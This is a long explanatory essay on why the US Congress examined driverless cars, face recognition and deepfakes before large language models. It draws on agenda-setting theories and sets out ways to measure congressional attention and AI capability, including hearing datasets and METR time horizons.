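# Which AI capabilities lawmakers and agencies attend to, and who shapes the choice

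## Why official attention is scarce and how subjects compete for it

Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems receive official consideration and others do not. Political scientists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly in areas such as city government, pesticides and poverty. In artificial intelligence (AI) policy, the question is which capability areas receive regulatory attention. A capability area is a kind of task that AI systems can do, such as driving, recognising faces, making synthetic media or producing language and code. Regulatory attention is the time and formal effort that legislatures and agencies give a subject, as shown by hearings, bills, reports and requests for comment.

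The US Congress examined driverless cars, face recognition and deepfakes (synthetic images, video or audio of real people) before it turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and their capabilities in hacking and biology. People who think this order poorly matched where the technology was advancing disagree about the reason for it. Officials may have learned of these capabilities late, someone may have steered their attention elsewhere, or they may have reasonably decided to address existing harms before possible future ones.

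### Hearings, bills, reports and requests for comment

A hearing is a session, usually public, at which a congressional committee questions witnesses. Ban, Park and You list four purposes for hearings in *How Are Politicians Informed*: gathering information and opinion on legislation, overseeing executive agencies, investigating events and, in the Senate, considering the president's nominees. The committee chair, who comes from the majority party, chooses the witnesses, though since 1970 the rules have let minority members call their own on at least one day of each hearing. Many hearings concern no bill. A committee can hold one to learn about a subject before anyone has drafted a law, so an exploratory hearing is a fairly early sign of interest in a new technology.

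House and Senate rules give each committee a jurisdiction, the list of subjects it may act on. These lists follow old divisions of government business such as commerce, the judiciary, agriculture and the armed forces. The committees that deal with vehicle safety can take up driverless cars without much argument. But a model that writes software, essays and legal briefs falls under many committees' jurisdictions, and no single committee covers all of its uses. Several chairs may claim the subject, or none may take it up.

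A bill is a draft law that a member introduces and the chamber then refers to a committee, which most bills never get past. A member can introduce a bill without anyone else's agreement, so a bill by itself is weak evidence of effort, less than a hearing and far less than a committee vote. An agency report is a study by a department or office of the executive branch. Congress also has its own offices that write reports, including the Government Accountability Office, its auditor. In a request for comment, an agency publishes questions that anyone may answer, and the answers go into a docket, the public file of the proceeding. A proposed rule sometimes follows. Because the agency chooses the questions, it has partly selected the subjects before any comments arrive. This early choice is even more concentrated in the European Union, where the European Commission proposes nearly all laws. A subject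 missing from its draft has to be added by amendment from the European Parliament or the Council, where the member governments sit.

None of these bodies can cover everything. Ban and colleagues assembled records of 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. That is roughly 1,250 hearings a year, with about ten witnesses each, for all the federal government's business. When a committee spends a morning on one AI capability, it has less time for other subjects, and the same few staff members have to prepare all of its hearings.

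Technical help is scarce too. In 1995 a new Republican majority in the House led cuts to Congress's internal resources that eliminated the Office of Technology Assessment, which had given members arguably neutral advice on emerging technologies. Ban and colleagues compared committees before and after the cuts. The committees that had relied most on information from inside Congress invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses after the cuts, rather than making up the loss with outside scientists.

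Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, argue that American policymakers get far too much information, some solid and some heavily biased, from agencies, reporters, academics and interest groups, and that sorting it is harder than finding it. So a warning in an agency's report shows that a committee chair could have known of it, but not that any chair did.

### How subjects rise and fade

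The best-known account of how a subject gets official attention is in the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces it to the "garbage can" model of 1972, in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon described three streams of activity. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem because of statistics, complaints about an existing programme, or a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible event that draws officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists work on remedies and discard those that look unworkable or conflict with prevailing values. The politics stream consists of public mood, interest-group activity and who holds office.

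The streams run separately most of the time. In DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis's summary of the theory, a policy window is an often brief chance to join them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress how often people miss it. Attention tends to jump to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch, so most windows close unused, and a solution may have to exist before the window opens.

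A crash involving a driverless car draws official attention to vehicle safety, which has a century of rules that a drafter can adapt. A new ability in a language model may cause no visible event. If it does cause one, the remedy already prepared may have been written for last year's systems, because the technology changes within months.

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff 2023) applied the framework to AI, coding 63 strategy documents that the US federal government curated between 2016 and 2020. The documents contained many general statements about ethics, but the overwhelming majority of the focusing events and indicators in them were economic or geopolitical. Privacy, transparency and trust received considerable attention, and fairness, inequality and human rights received somewhat less. Schiff's preliminary explanation concerns the policy stream. Privacy appears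 to have technical fixes, whereas seriously addressing inequality would conflict with American political values. If he is right, policymakers can know about a harm and still not act on it because it has no acceptable remedy.

Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, identifies the flexibility of Kingdon's streams metaphor as a weakness. It fits most contexts, and most scholars apply it superficially. Almost any outcome can be described as a meeting of streams once it has happened. Evidence could disprove only the claim that the event and the workable remedy come before the law.

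Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones observe instead that policy on a subject barely changes for years and then changes suddenly. Their theory, punctuated equilibrium, attributes both the stability and the sudden change to the same institutions. A small community of officials, legislators and interest groups handles a subject according to a shared understanding of what it is about, called a policy image, and pays little attention to information that does not fit. Jones and Baumgartner recall that agricultural officials once treated pesticides as a matter of crop yields and considered environmental evidence irrelevant. Their main example of an image collapsing is nuclear power. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones 1991), the proposal for their first book on the theory, describes Americans who in 1955 expected atomic electricity "too cheap to meter" and two decades later were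 just as sure that it was dangerous. Once an image collapses, committees, courts and agencies outside the old community claim authority over the subject, and policy changes quickly. This can happen without a change in the rules of government; *Essays on Policy Dynamics* describes one institutional system producing many small adjustments and a significant number of radical departures.

On this theory, official attention should be uneven even when technical progress is steady, with years of neglect followed by a rush of activity out of proportion to the latest advance. Testing this requires a separate measure of what was happening in the world, because a surge of hearings might be a proportionate response to a sudden jump in capability. Such sudden change is a real possibility in AI, though it seldom was with subjects such as poverty.

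The economist Anthony Downs was more interested in how attention ends. In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) described a five-stage issue-attention cycle. At first, experts worry but the public does not. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also very confident that the problem can be solved. People gradually realise what the solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the causes of the problem. They grow discouraged or bored, and a newer problem takes over. After that, the old problem attracts only occasional interest, though an agency or programme created to deal with it usually remains. Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if only a minority suffers from it, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from its causes, and it is not, or is no longer, exciting in itself.

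Face recognition errors seem to meet the first two of Downs's conditions, since few people suffer from them and both police forces and vendors benefit from the technology. His model therefore suggests that official interest in an AI harm will fade before the harm is resolved, even if nobody tries to make that happen, and will fade faster when a more novel capability arrives.

The issue-attention cycle began as one man's impression. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested it by recording 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of federal organisations between 1933 and 1982 from the *United States Government Manual*. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade, though some peaks were much sharper than others: 67 percent of environmental activity fell in the 1970s, while natural resources had only 29 percent in its busiest decade. Activity declined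 only partially afterwards. In the areas where the data allowed a comparison, it averaged 66 percent more after the peak decade than before it. Peters and Hogwood acknowledge that reorganising an agency is not the same as changing policy, and they did not count hearings. Still, the result suggests that if Congress takes up an AI capability early, some official activity on it will continue long after the excitement fades.

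### How subjects stay off the agenda

All of these theories follow problems that somebody has managed to raise. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, political scientists at Bryn Mawr College, thought that scholars who studied only open decisions were missing half of politics. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) distinguishes taking part in a decision and winning from working to sustain the values and procedures that keep an issue out of public view. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) calls the second practice nondecision-making, which means limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues. Bachrach and Baratz conceded that a nondecision is invisible by definition, but argued that researchers can still discern the grievance that never became an issue and the rules and values that stopped it.

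Bachrach and Baratz give the example of a small American town that two sociologists had studied under the name Springdale. Its school administrators had real grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed there, that the town settled every question by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals. No one had voted against them or threatened them. In New Haven, a citizens' commission never vetoed a proposal by the mayor, which the political scientist Robert Dahl took as a sign that the commission was weak. Bachrach and Baratz replied in their 1962 paper that it might as plausibly have been so strong that the mayor proposed nothing it would oppose.

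Applied to AI, the argument implies that a capability may never get a hearing if regulating it would hurt a powerful interest. Lawmakers anticipate the reaction and choose another subject, so there may be no record of lobbying either. Finding few records of corporate opposition would then prove very little, because there would be just as few if the companies did not care.

Bachrach and Baratz's account of power still required a grievance, even a hidden one. In *Power: A Radical View*, the sociologist Steven Lukes argued that the most effective power prevents the grievance from forming by shaping what people perceive and want, and that those who hold such power may do this without intending to. A legislature under this kind of influence would not feel any pressure to leave a capability alone. Its members would sincerely regard rapid development as the national interest and questions about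 it as slightly foolish, and many of their constituents would agree. Lukes acknowledges that such influence is hard to prove, because without open conflict it is difficult to tell an induced consensus from a real one. The idea is therefore hard to apply to AI policy without some comparison, such as officials who changed their view of a subject after a change in who was informing them.

### Delay, diversion and selection by harm

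Lag is the time between a capability advance and the first official activity devoted to it. A long lag is compatible with every explanation of the mismatch, so its length alone can't show which one is right. Telling them apart requires evidence of what officials knew during the lag and what they and others did.

Under the delay explanation, officials learned about a capability late. This explanation gains support if their statements and questions show surprise, if their own agencies had written little about the capability, or if activity followed soon after they found out. It also gains support if lags are longer for capabilities that show only in technical tests than for those anyone can see on a road or a screen. Evidence that the relevant people already knew counts against it, such as a briefing to the committee, testimony describing the advance, or an agency report sent to the chair,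 as does a long silence after such a warning. Given Jones and Baumgartner's point about surplus information, a document in a government archive is weaker evidence of knowledge than a question a member asked aloud.

Diversion means that an interested party deliberately moved official attention away from a subject. Showing it requires evidence that the party had a motive, that it acted before attention shifted, and that the shift would not have happened otherwise. Motive is the easiest to show, because nearly every company has a reason to prefer that legislators look elsewhere. The act might be a lobbying campaign, a choice of which subjects to press with committee staff, or funding for research. Most accusations will be hard to support on the third point, because it requires a comparison, such as with a legislature the party did not reach, a similar subject on which it made no effort, or the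 trend before the campaign began. Downs's cycle is always an alternative explanation, because attention drifts away from old subjects by itself.

The charge that someone drew official attention away from an area is false if the attention shifted before they acted. A fall in the area's attention share, its part of all AI-related official activity in a period, doesn't prove the charge either. That share can fall while the number of hearings on the area rises, because other areas grew faster.

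Bachrach and Baratz faced the objection that their approach required mind-reading, and answered that courts routinely infer intent from behaviour. Praising regulation in public while lobbyists work to strip the bill of substance, for example, is evidence of an organisation's intent. But Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that "nondecision" lumps together the effects of covert control and those of a general bias in the system. Diversion requires someone to steer attention, covertly or openly. A committee that neglects a subject because it shares the industry's outlook has not been diverted, even if the industry benefits. Diversion also differs from regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence produces policy that serves it at the public's expense, since a company can distract a committee and still lose the vote.

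The explanation most favourable to officials is selection by harm, in which they knew roughly what the technology could do but gave their limited time to injuries, wrongful arrests or frauds that had already occurred instead of to technical progress. Official activity that followed recorded harm and grew with it, including in areas where the technology had hardly improved, would support this explanation. Officials discussing the newer capability and giving reasons for putting it second would be stronger evidence. Early hearings on a capability that had not yet hurt anyone would count against it, as would years of silence about one that was hurting large numbers of people.

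Reacting to one shocking event is not enough to make officials' choice of subject reasonable. Such focusing events favour vivid harms, and Downs observed that conditions are usually far worse before the public takes an interest than by the time it does. A reasonable choice weighs harms in rough proportion, so that officials could give time to a dull injury to many people over a spectacular injury to a few. Even then, waiting for damage works tolerably only where harm arrives gradually and officials can correct course, as with errors in a product that spreads city by city. Where the first serious instance might be very large, a record of past harm is a poor guide to what deserves a hearing.

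## How attention and capability are measured

To choose between delay, diversion and selection by harm, a researcher has to know how much official activity each capability area received, when that activity began, and how advanced the technology was then. Governments publish most of the record, but nobody can read all of it, so researchers usually search it for keywords.

### Searching the official record

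*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives counts of congressional documents that mention AI. For the report, analysts at Bloomberg Government, a subscription data service, searched for a dozen AI-specific keywords. In the 116th Congress (2019–2020), they found 173 pieces of legislation, 70 committee reports and 243 reports by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house research staff, that used at least one. The legislation figure includes bills that never got past introduction.

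For the same edition, the McKinsey Global Institute searched the Congressional Record, which reports floor proceedings in both chambers, for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". It counted each event once, however many members spoke. For the British and Canadian parliaments it counted each remark separately, so ten members discussing AI could add ten to the British total but only one to the American total. McKinsey did not search for the abbreviations "AI" and "ML". This avoids some false hits, since agricultural witnesses use "AI" for avian influenza, but it misses speakers who never use either full term.

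For committee hearings, researchers can use *CoCoHD* (Congress Committee Hearing Dataset), which Hiray, Liu and colleagues (2024) compiled from GovInfo, the website of the US Government Publishing Office. It has records of 32,697 hearings held by 86 committees between January 1997 and January 2024, and transcripts of 32,435 of them. Each record has an identifier, the title, date, chamber and committee, the members and witnesses, any bill numbers, a table of contents and a list of prepared statements. Hiray and colleagues also standardised GovInfo's inconsistent committee names, identified the subcommittees in 17,507 hearings and counted how often each member spoke. A researcher can use the dataset to find the first hearing with face recognition in its title, see who testified, and check in the transcript whether the chair asked about it.

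The dataset has gaps because committees don't have to publish transcripts, and those they do publish can take months or years to appear. When Hiray and colleagues collected the transcripts, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles vehicle safety, had none available for 2021 and 2022, because it had prioritized video during the pandemic, and only a few for 2023. That gap covers the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A search for the first hearing on a capability could therefore give a date that is too late.

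### The totals over time

The totals have grown a great deal, mostly since 2022. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 136 mentions of AI in committee reports in the 118th Congress (2023–24), up 83.8 percent on the Congress before, which implies 74 in 2021–22. These figures may not be comparable with the 70 reports from 2019–20, because Bloomberg Government's analysts used a dozen keywords, while the later series tracks mentions of artificial intelligence. Members of Congress proposed 171 AI-related bills in 2023 and 221 in 2024. Four passed in 2024.

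The committee-report series ends there. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) drops it and instead measures congressional attention by the number of witnesses at AI-related hearings, which was 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Federal regulations that mention AI rose from 25 in 2023 to 59 in 2024, and the 2026 edition gives 58 for 2025. Both measures had stopped rising by 2025.

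Small differences between editions mean little. The 2025 edition counts 27 AI-related laws in the United States from 2016 to 2024, while the 2026 edition counts 25 from 2016 to 2025. The total fell because HAI changed its method, not because Congress repealed any laws. Both editions also count an omnibus law, such as the annual defence authorisation, as one law however many AI provisions it contains.

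### Where keyword counts fail

Speakers at a hearing on driverless cars may say only "automated vehicles", and those at one on face recognition only "biometrics", so a search for "artificial intelligence" would miss both hearings. The witness figures in the 2026 edition are probably too low for this reason. They show only six House witnesses on transportation and autonomous systems from 2017 to 2025, fewer than appear at one average hearing. For 2017, the year the House passed a bill on driverless cars, they show five witnesses on all AI subjects across both chambers. Congress heard more testimony than that when it worked on driverless cars, so whoever compiled the figures probably began with hearings labelled as AI and missed the hearings on cars, which had other labels. Stanford HAI acknowledges a similar problem in its count of state laws, which includes only those with the phrase "artificial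 intelligence" in the final text.

Searches also return irrelevant material. Hiray and colleagues measured how much in a case study of energy policy. They started with the words "fossil", "fuel", "renewable" and "energy", used software to expand the list to 100 related words, and found about 160,000 matching sentences in Energy and Commerce hearings. They then read a sample of 1,000 and judged 291 irrelevant. Some of these only named committees or officials, and this committee's name includes "energy". The search's precision, the proportion of its hits that were relevant, was therefore about 71 percent. Its recall, the proportion of all relevant sentences that it found, is unknown because nobody read a sample of the sentences it discarded. Poor recall is the more serious problem when dating the start of official attention, because researchers can remove false hits by reading them but have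 no way to notice a missed hearing in the results.

A simple count gives a morning-long hearing on face recognition the same weight as a confirmation hearing in which one senator asks a nominee one question about AI. AI Analytics' *GovInfo Congressional Hearings* explains that a full-text search also covers the letters, exhibits and later written answers from witnesses that are published with a hearing, so a mention may not have been spoken at the hearing itself. Searching only titles excludes passing mentions but also misses a long exchange about chatbots in a hearing on consumer protection. Researchers can instead weight each hearing by the proportion of its sentences that concern the subject, which requires a transcript.

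The rise since 2022 is partly relabelling, because after ChatGPT people began to use "AI" for many things they would earlier have called algorithms, analytics or automation. Relabelling is unlikely to explain a sevenfold increase in witnesses in one year, but the counts can't show how much of that increase was new interest.

Some organisations read the bills instead. The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), from the law firm Steptoe, groups active bills under headings such as civil liberties and consumer protections, or restrictions on developers and deployers. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, sorts bills into five categories by what each is meant to achieve. Reading the bills removes most false hits, but these headings describe a bill's purpose, not the capability it concerns. A bill on police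 use of face recognition and a bill on chatbots' handling of personal data could both come under civil liberties, so anyone comparing capability areas has to sort the bills again.

### Measuring what AI systems can do

Researchers usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and each field has its own. In face recognition, the usual measure is an error rate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reports the false non-match rate, which is how often a system fails to recognise that two photographs show the same person. The false match rate is how often a system mistakes one person for another. A developer can lower either rate by accepting more errors of the other kind, so neither rate is very informative without the other. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* advises treating one-to-one verification, as in unlocking a phone, separately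 from searching a database for an unknown face. It also warns that some photographs in one of the tests are labelled with the wrong name, so even the best system cannot get a perfect score.

Most language model benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers, which stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead uses the time a human expert would need to complete a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed with a given reliability. The time horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, which may be only minutes for a five-hour task.

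Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the calculation. METR collects completion times from people who do the tasks, and runs each model about eight times on each task. It then fits a logistic curve relating the model's probability of success to the logarithm of the human time *t*:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − β ln *t*)))

Here α reflects the model's general success rate, and β reflects how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* equals one half, which is exp(α/β). The 80 percent horizon is exp((α − ln 4)/β), and is always shorter.

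METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At this rate, the horizon would grow about 100-fold during a two-year Congress.

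Models do worse on tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress on other kinds of task may not have accelerated in the same way.

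The horizon also depends heavily on which tasks are tested. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks, and METR had few very long ones and had often guessed how long those would take humans. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to another set of tasks and estimates about 38 hours for the same model. Longer tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

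Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. Naam compared the 80 percent horizons that forecasters infer from models' benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own internal use. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a strong reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to take over any three-day job, but a weaker reason not to use horizons to establish the order in which abilities arrived.

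Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that there is no proper scale for measuring progress even within a single capability area, let alone across all of them. A degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but there is no reason to think that a rise from 40 to 50 percent on a benchmark is the same improvement as a rise from 80 to 90. *General capability* accepts that a higher score usually means a better model, but not that it shows how much better. Comparing progress between areas is harder still. A person recognises a face in about a second, so a time horizon can't measure progress in face recognition. Driving has no natural length, and what matters there is how often the car crashes or needs a human to take over. It is therefore unclear what it would mean to say that "language models advanced three times as fast as driverless cars". Researchers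 can instead compare dates, such as when systems in each area first passed some stated threshold.

### Attention share and lag

Attention share can be written as a formula. For a capability area *a* in a period *t*,

attention share = *n*(*a*, *t*) / *N*(*t*)

where *n* is the number of items of official activity concerning the area, and *N* is the number of all AI-related items in that period. The items should be of one kind, since bills would otherwise swamp hearings in the total. A hearing that covers two areas has to be divided between them, or the shares will add up to more than one.

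Both *n* and *N* depend on the keyword list. Suppose a researcher searches one year of hearings twice, first with a narrow list, "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and then with a wide list that adds "automated vehicle", "self-driving", "chatbot" and "language model". In this example, the numbers are invented and each hearing concerns only one area.

| Area (invented numbers) | Hearings, narrow list | Share | Hearings, wide list | Share |
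|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 6 | 12% | 36 | 43% |
| Language models | 14 | 28% | 18 | 21% |
| Other AI subjects | 30 | 60% | 30 | 36% |
| Total | 50 | 100% | 84 | 100% |

Language models received more than twice as much attention as driving when measured with the narrow list of terms, but only half as much with the wide list, even though the legislature's activity was the same. The wide list added 30 hearings on driving, because witnesses there had talked about vehicles. It added only four on language models, because people who discuss those nearly always say "artificial intelligence" as well. The narrow list is a fair measure of what legislators call AI. The wide list is better for comparing capability areas, provided that the researcher gives every area an equally thorough set of terms and uses the same list for every year.

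Lag is a difference between two dates:

lag = date of the first official activity devoted to the area − date of the capability advance

The first date can be too late if the keyword list misses an early hearing, or too early if the researcher counts passing mentions instead of requiring activity devoted to the area. The second date depends on which advance the researcher chooses. For software tasks, one researcher might use the first language model with a one-hour time horizon, and another the first with an eight-hour horizon. Those horizons are three doublings apart, or nearly 11 months at the rate in METR's November update, so the two researchers' lags for the same hearing would differ by that much.

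The lag is negative if a committee examines an ability before any system has it. If no committee has acted yet, the lag is still growing, and a researcher can give only a minimum. Leaving these cases out of an average would make a legislature look quicker than it is.

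## Driverless cars, face recognition and deepfakes: areas Congress examined early

Driverless cars have a negative lag, because Congress examined them before any company was selling rides in one. The House Transportation Committee's *How Autonomous Vehicles Will Shape the Future of Surface Transportation* (2014) is the printed record of a hearing on 19 November 2013. A trade magazine's account, OEM Off-Highway's *Congress hears testimony on creating policies to promote development of autonomous vehicles*, put the technology 10 to 20 years away from consumers. Congress looked at face recognition even earlier, in 2012. It reached deepfakes in mid-2019, about eighteen months after face-swapping software first spread online. Only one of the main federal bills on these subjects became law, almost six years after the first House hearing.

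### Driverless cars

The best public measure of progress came from California, which required companies testing driverless cars there to report disengagements, times when a human driver had to take over because the software failed or to stay safe. Google's cars averaged one about every 1,250 miles in 2015 and one every 5,000 miles in 2016. By 2018 Waymo, the company Google's project had become, reported one every 11,000 miles. Because companies chose their own roads and decided which takeovers counted, the figures are better for tracking one company over time than for comparing companies.

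Congress held more hearings on driverless cars over the same years. *Autonomous Vehicle Hearings Since 2013* (2023), from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, lists 22 between May 2013 and July 2023, five of them in 2017. Together they lasted about 55 hours.

The Senate hearing of 15 March 2016 was the seventh on the list. In the hearing notice, *Hands Off* (2016), the Senate Commerce Committee asked witnesses to discuss the government's role in "removing unnecessary hurdles" and their own plans for getting consumers to adopt the technology. Four of the five witnesses came from companies: Google, General Motors, the parts maker Delphi and the ride-hailing firm Lyft. The fifth was Missy Cummings, who directed a laboratory at Duke University.

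The industry expected rapid progress. Six months after the hearing, Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years. But the U.S. Senate's record of a June 2017 hearing includes a Reuters article in which Moody's, the credit-rating agency, predicted that adoption was several decades away.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the SELF DRIVE Act by 54 votes to none on 27 July 2017, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *SELF DRIVE Act to Face House Floor Vote* (2017). ProPublica's bill tracker shows that the full House passed it by voice vote on 6 September, under a procedure that allowed forty minutes of debate. According to Minott's *Legislation to limit regulation on self-driving cars* (2017), the bill required cybersecurity and privacy protections but mainly removed obstacles. It would have let a manufacturer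 obtain exemptions from federal safety standards for 25,000 cars in the first year, ten times the existing limit. The bill also provided for preemption, which means that federal law overrides state rules on the same subject. State governments took an interest in this provision, and the National Conference of State Legislatures' *House Passes Autonomous Vehicle Bill Expanding Federal Pre-emption* (2017) mentions two letters that the conference and other state groups, including the governors' association, issued while the House was considering the bill.

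The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on 7 September, and the bill went no further. In October the committee approved its own version, the AV START Act. Several Democratic senators objected that the act did too little for safety and were still holding it up the following spring.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly changed how it classified her, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator had been looking at a phone. The AV START bill expired at the end of that year without a vote in the full Senate.

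A bill to get more driverless cars onto the road was already waiting in the Senate, and the crash helped to close that policy window. Few hearings followed. Chamber of Progress lists three more in 2018, on insurance, on roads and bridges, and on innovation in transport generally, and then one a year until 2023. The Senate Commerce Committee did not return to the subject until 20 November 2019, the day after the safety board met to adopt its findings.

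Deployment was much slower than Zimmer had predicted. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021, the year he had expected driverless cars to carry most of its passengers. In May 2025 Waymo had about 1,500 cars in service across four urban areas. The comparison with the bill's 25,000 is rough, because a driverless car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals may need no exemption. Still, the 2013 estimate of 10 to 20 years has proved more accurate than the 2016 forecasts.

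Congress therefore spent more time on driverless cars before one had killed a pedestrian than it did afterwards. It is hard to argue that members chose the topic because of harm, unless they were thinking of the harm human drivers cause. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and a member who believed the industry's forecasts could reasonably have thought that speeding up the technology would prevent many such deaths.

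### Face recognition

Technical progress in face recognition is much better documented, because a federal agency tested the technology repeatedly in the same way. In 2018 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST 2018) tested 127 algorithms from 39 developers on a database of 26.6 million photographs. Each search used a new photograph of someone whose picture was already in the database. The best software failed to find that picture in 0.2 percent of searches, compared with 4 percent in 2014 and 5 percent in 2010. Nearly all of the improvement came after 2014, as developers adopted convolutional neural networks, a machine-learning method suited to images.

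The first hearings came before this jump. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held *What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2012) on 18 July 2012. The next important record is the House Oversight Committee's *Law Enforcement's Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2017), from a hearing on 22 March 2017. According to *FBI facial recognition in spotlight at House Oversight hearing*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, much of the two-hour hearing concerned a Government Accountability Office report of May 2016 that criticised the FBI's use of the technology. In this case, a warning from Congress's own auditor reached a committee within ten months, and members questioned officials about it. The Republican chairman, Jason Chaffetz, asked whether the police should be able to search the faces of all citizens or only those of criminals.

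Witnesses in 2017 also told the committee that the software misidentified women and minorities more often than white men. Two tests in 2018 gave much more specific evidence for that complaint. In one, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru 2018) tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7 percent of the time, and about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8 percent of the time. These figures are not rates of mistaken identity, because guessing gender is a different task from identifying someone, but they showed that companies had sold systems with large racial differences in accuracy.

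*Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes the other test, in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) spent $12.33 to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, using Amazon's Rekognition software. The software wrongly matched 28 members, about one in 19. People of colour made up 20 percent of Congress and nearly 40 percent of the false matches. Amazon replied that it advised police to accept only matches with a score of at least 95 percent, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*. The ACLU had used the default setting of 80 percent. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer false matches, so the test is weak evidence about police departments that follow Amazon's advice, though better evidence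 about those that keep the default.

Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat and one of the 28, said at the House Oversight Committee's hearing *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* (2020) that before the ACLU's test "this issue was not even on my radar". This is direct evidence of delay, but only for one member, who had entered the House a few months after the 2017 hearing. The committee as a whole already knew about the subject, but the test gave it a story that members of both parties kept retelling.

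Elijah Cummings, the Democrat who chaired the House Oversight Committee in 2019, had another reason to examine face recognition. At the hearing on 22 May, published as *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), he recalled marching in Baltimore in 2015 after Freddie Gray died at the hands of the police, and learning later that officers had used face recognition to find and arrest protesters. He also said the committee's "extremely wide-ranging jurisdiction" let it examine federal agencies, states and companies. The FBI had still not fully carried out six of the auditor's priority recommendations three years after the report. More hearings followed on 4 June 2019 and 15 January 2020.

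In December 2019, NIST published tests of how the error rates of 189 face recognition algorithms vary with race, age and sex. When the software compared two photographs, it mistook different people for the same person more often if they were Asian or African American than if they were white, in many cases 10 to 100 times as often. In searches of an FBI database of mugshots, false matches were more common for African American women. Some algorithms did not show this pattern in searches, and those were among the most accurate.

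Carolyn Maloney, who had succeeded Cummings, took the errors as proof that the technology was not ready for use. Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, argued that vendors would soon fix the errors and that the greater danger was a government that identified people correctly and misused the result. His argument is strong, and the technical record mostly supports it. Improvements in accuracy weaken the objection based on errors but strengthen the one based on surveillance, since a more accurate system can follow more people.

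Maloney promised in January 2020 that the committee would introduce and vote on legislation in "the very near future", and Jim Jordan, its senior Republican, said that his side had a bill too, but no law followed. In June 2020 a group of Democrats announced a bill for a moratorium on government use (Office of Rep. Ayanna Pressley, *Reps. Pressley, Jayapal, Tlaib, Clarke & Sens. Markey, Merkley Announce Legislation*, 2020), which failed to advance. It was reintroduced in the next Congress (Biometric Update, *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium*) and again in March 2023 (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use*, 2023). Jayapal and four other Democrats tried once more in September 2026 (IANS, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*, 2026), without Republican sponsors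 despite the bipartisan concern at the hearing. Their bill would require federal agencies to get explicit authorisation from Congress to use biometric systems, according to Kimery's *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (2026).

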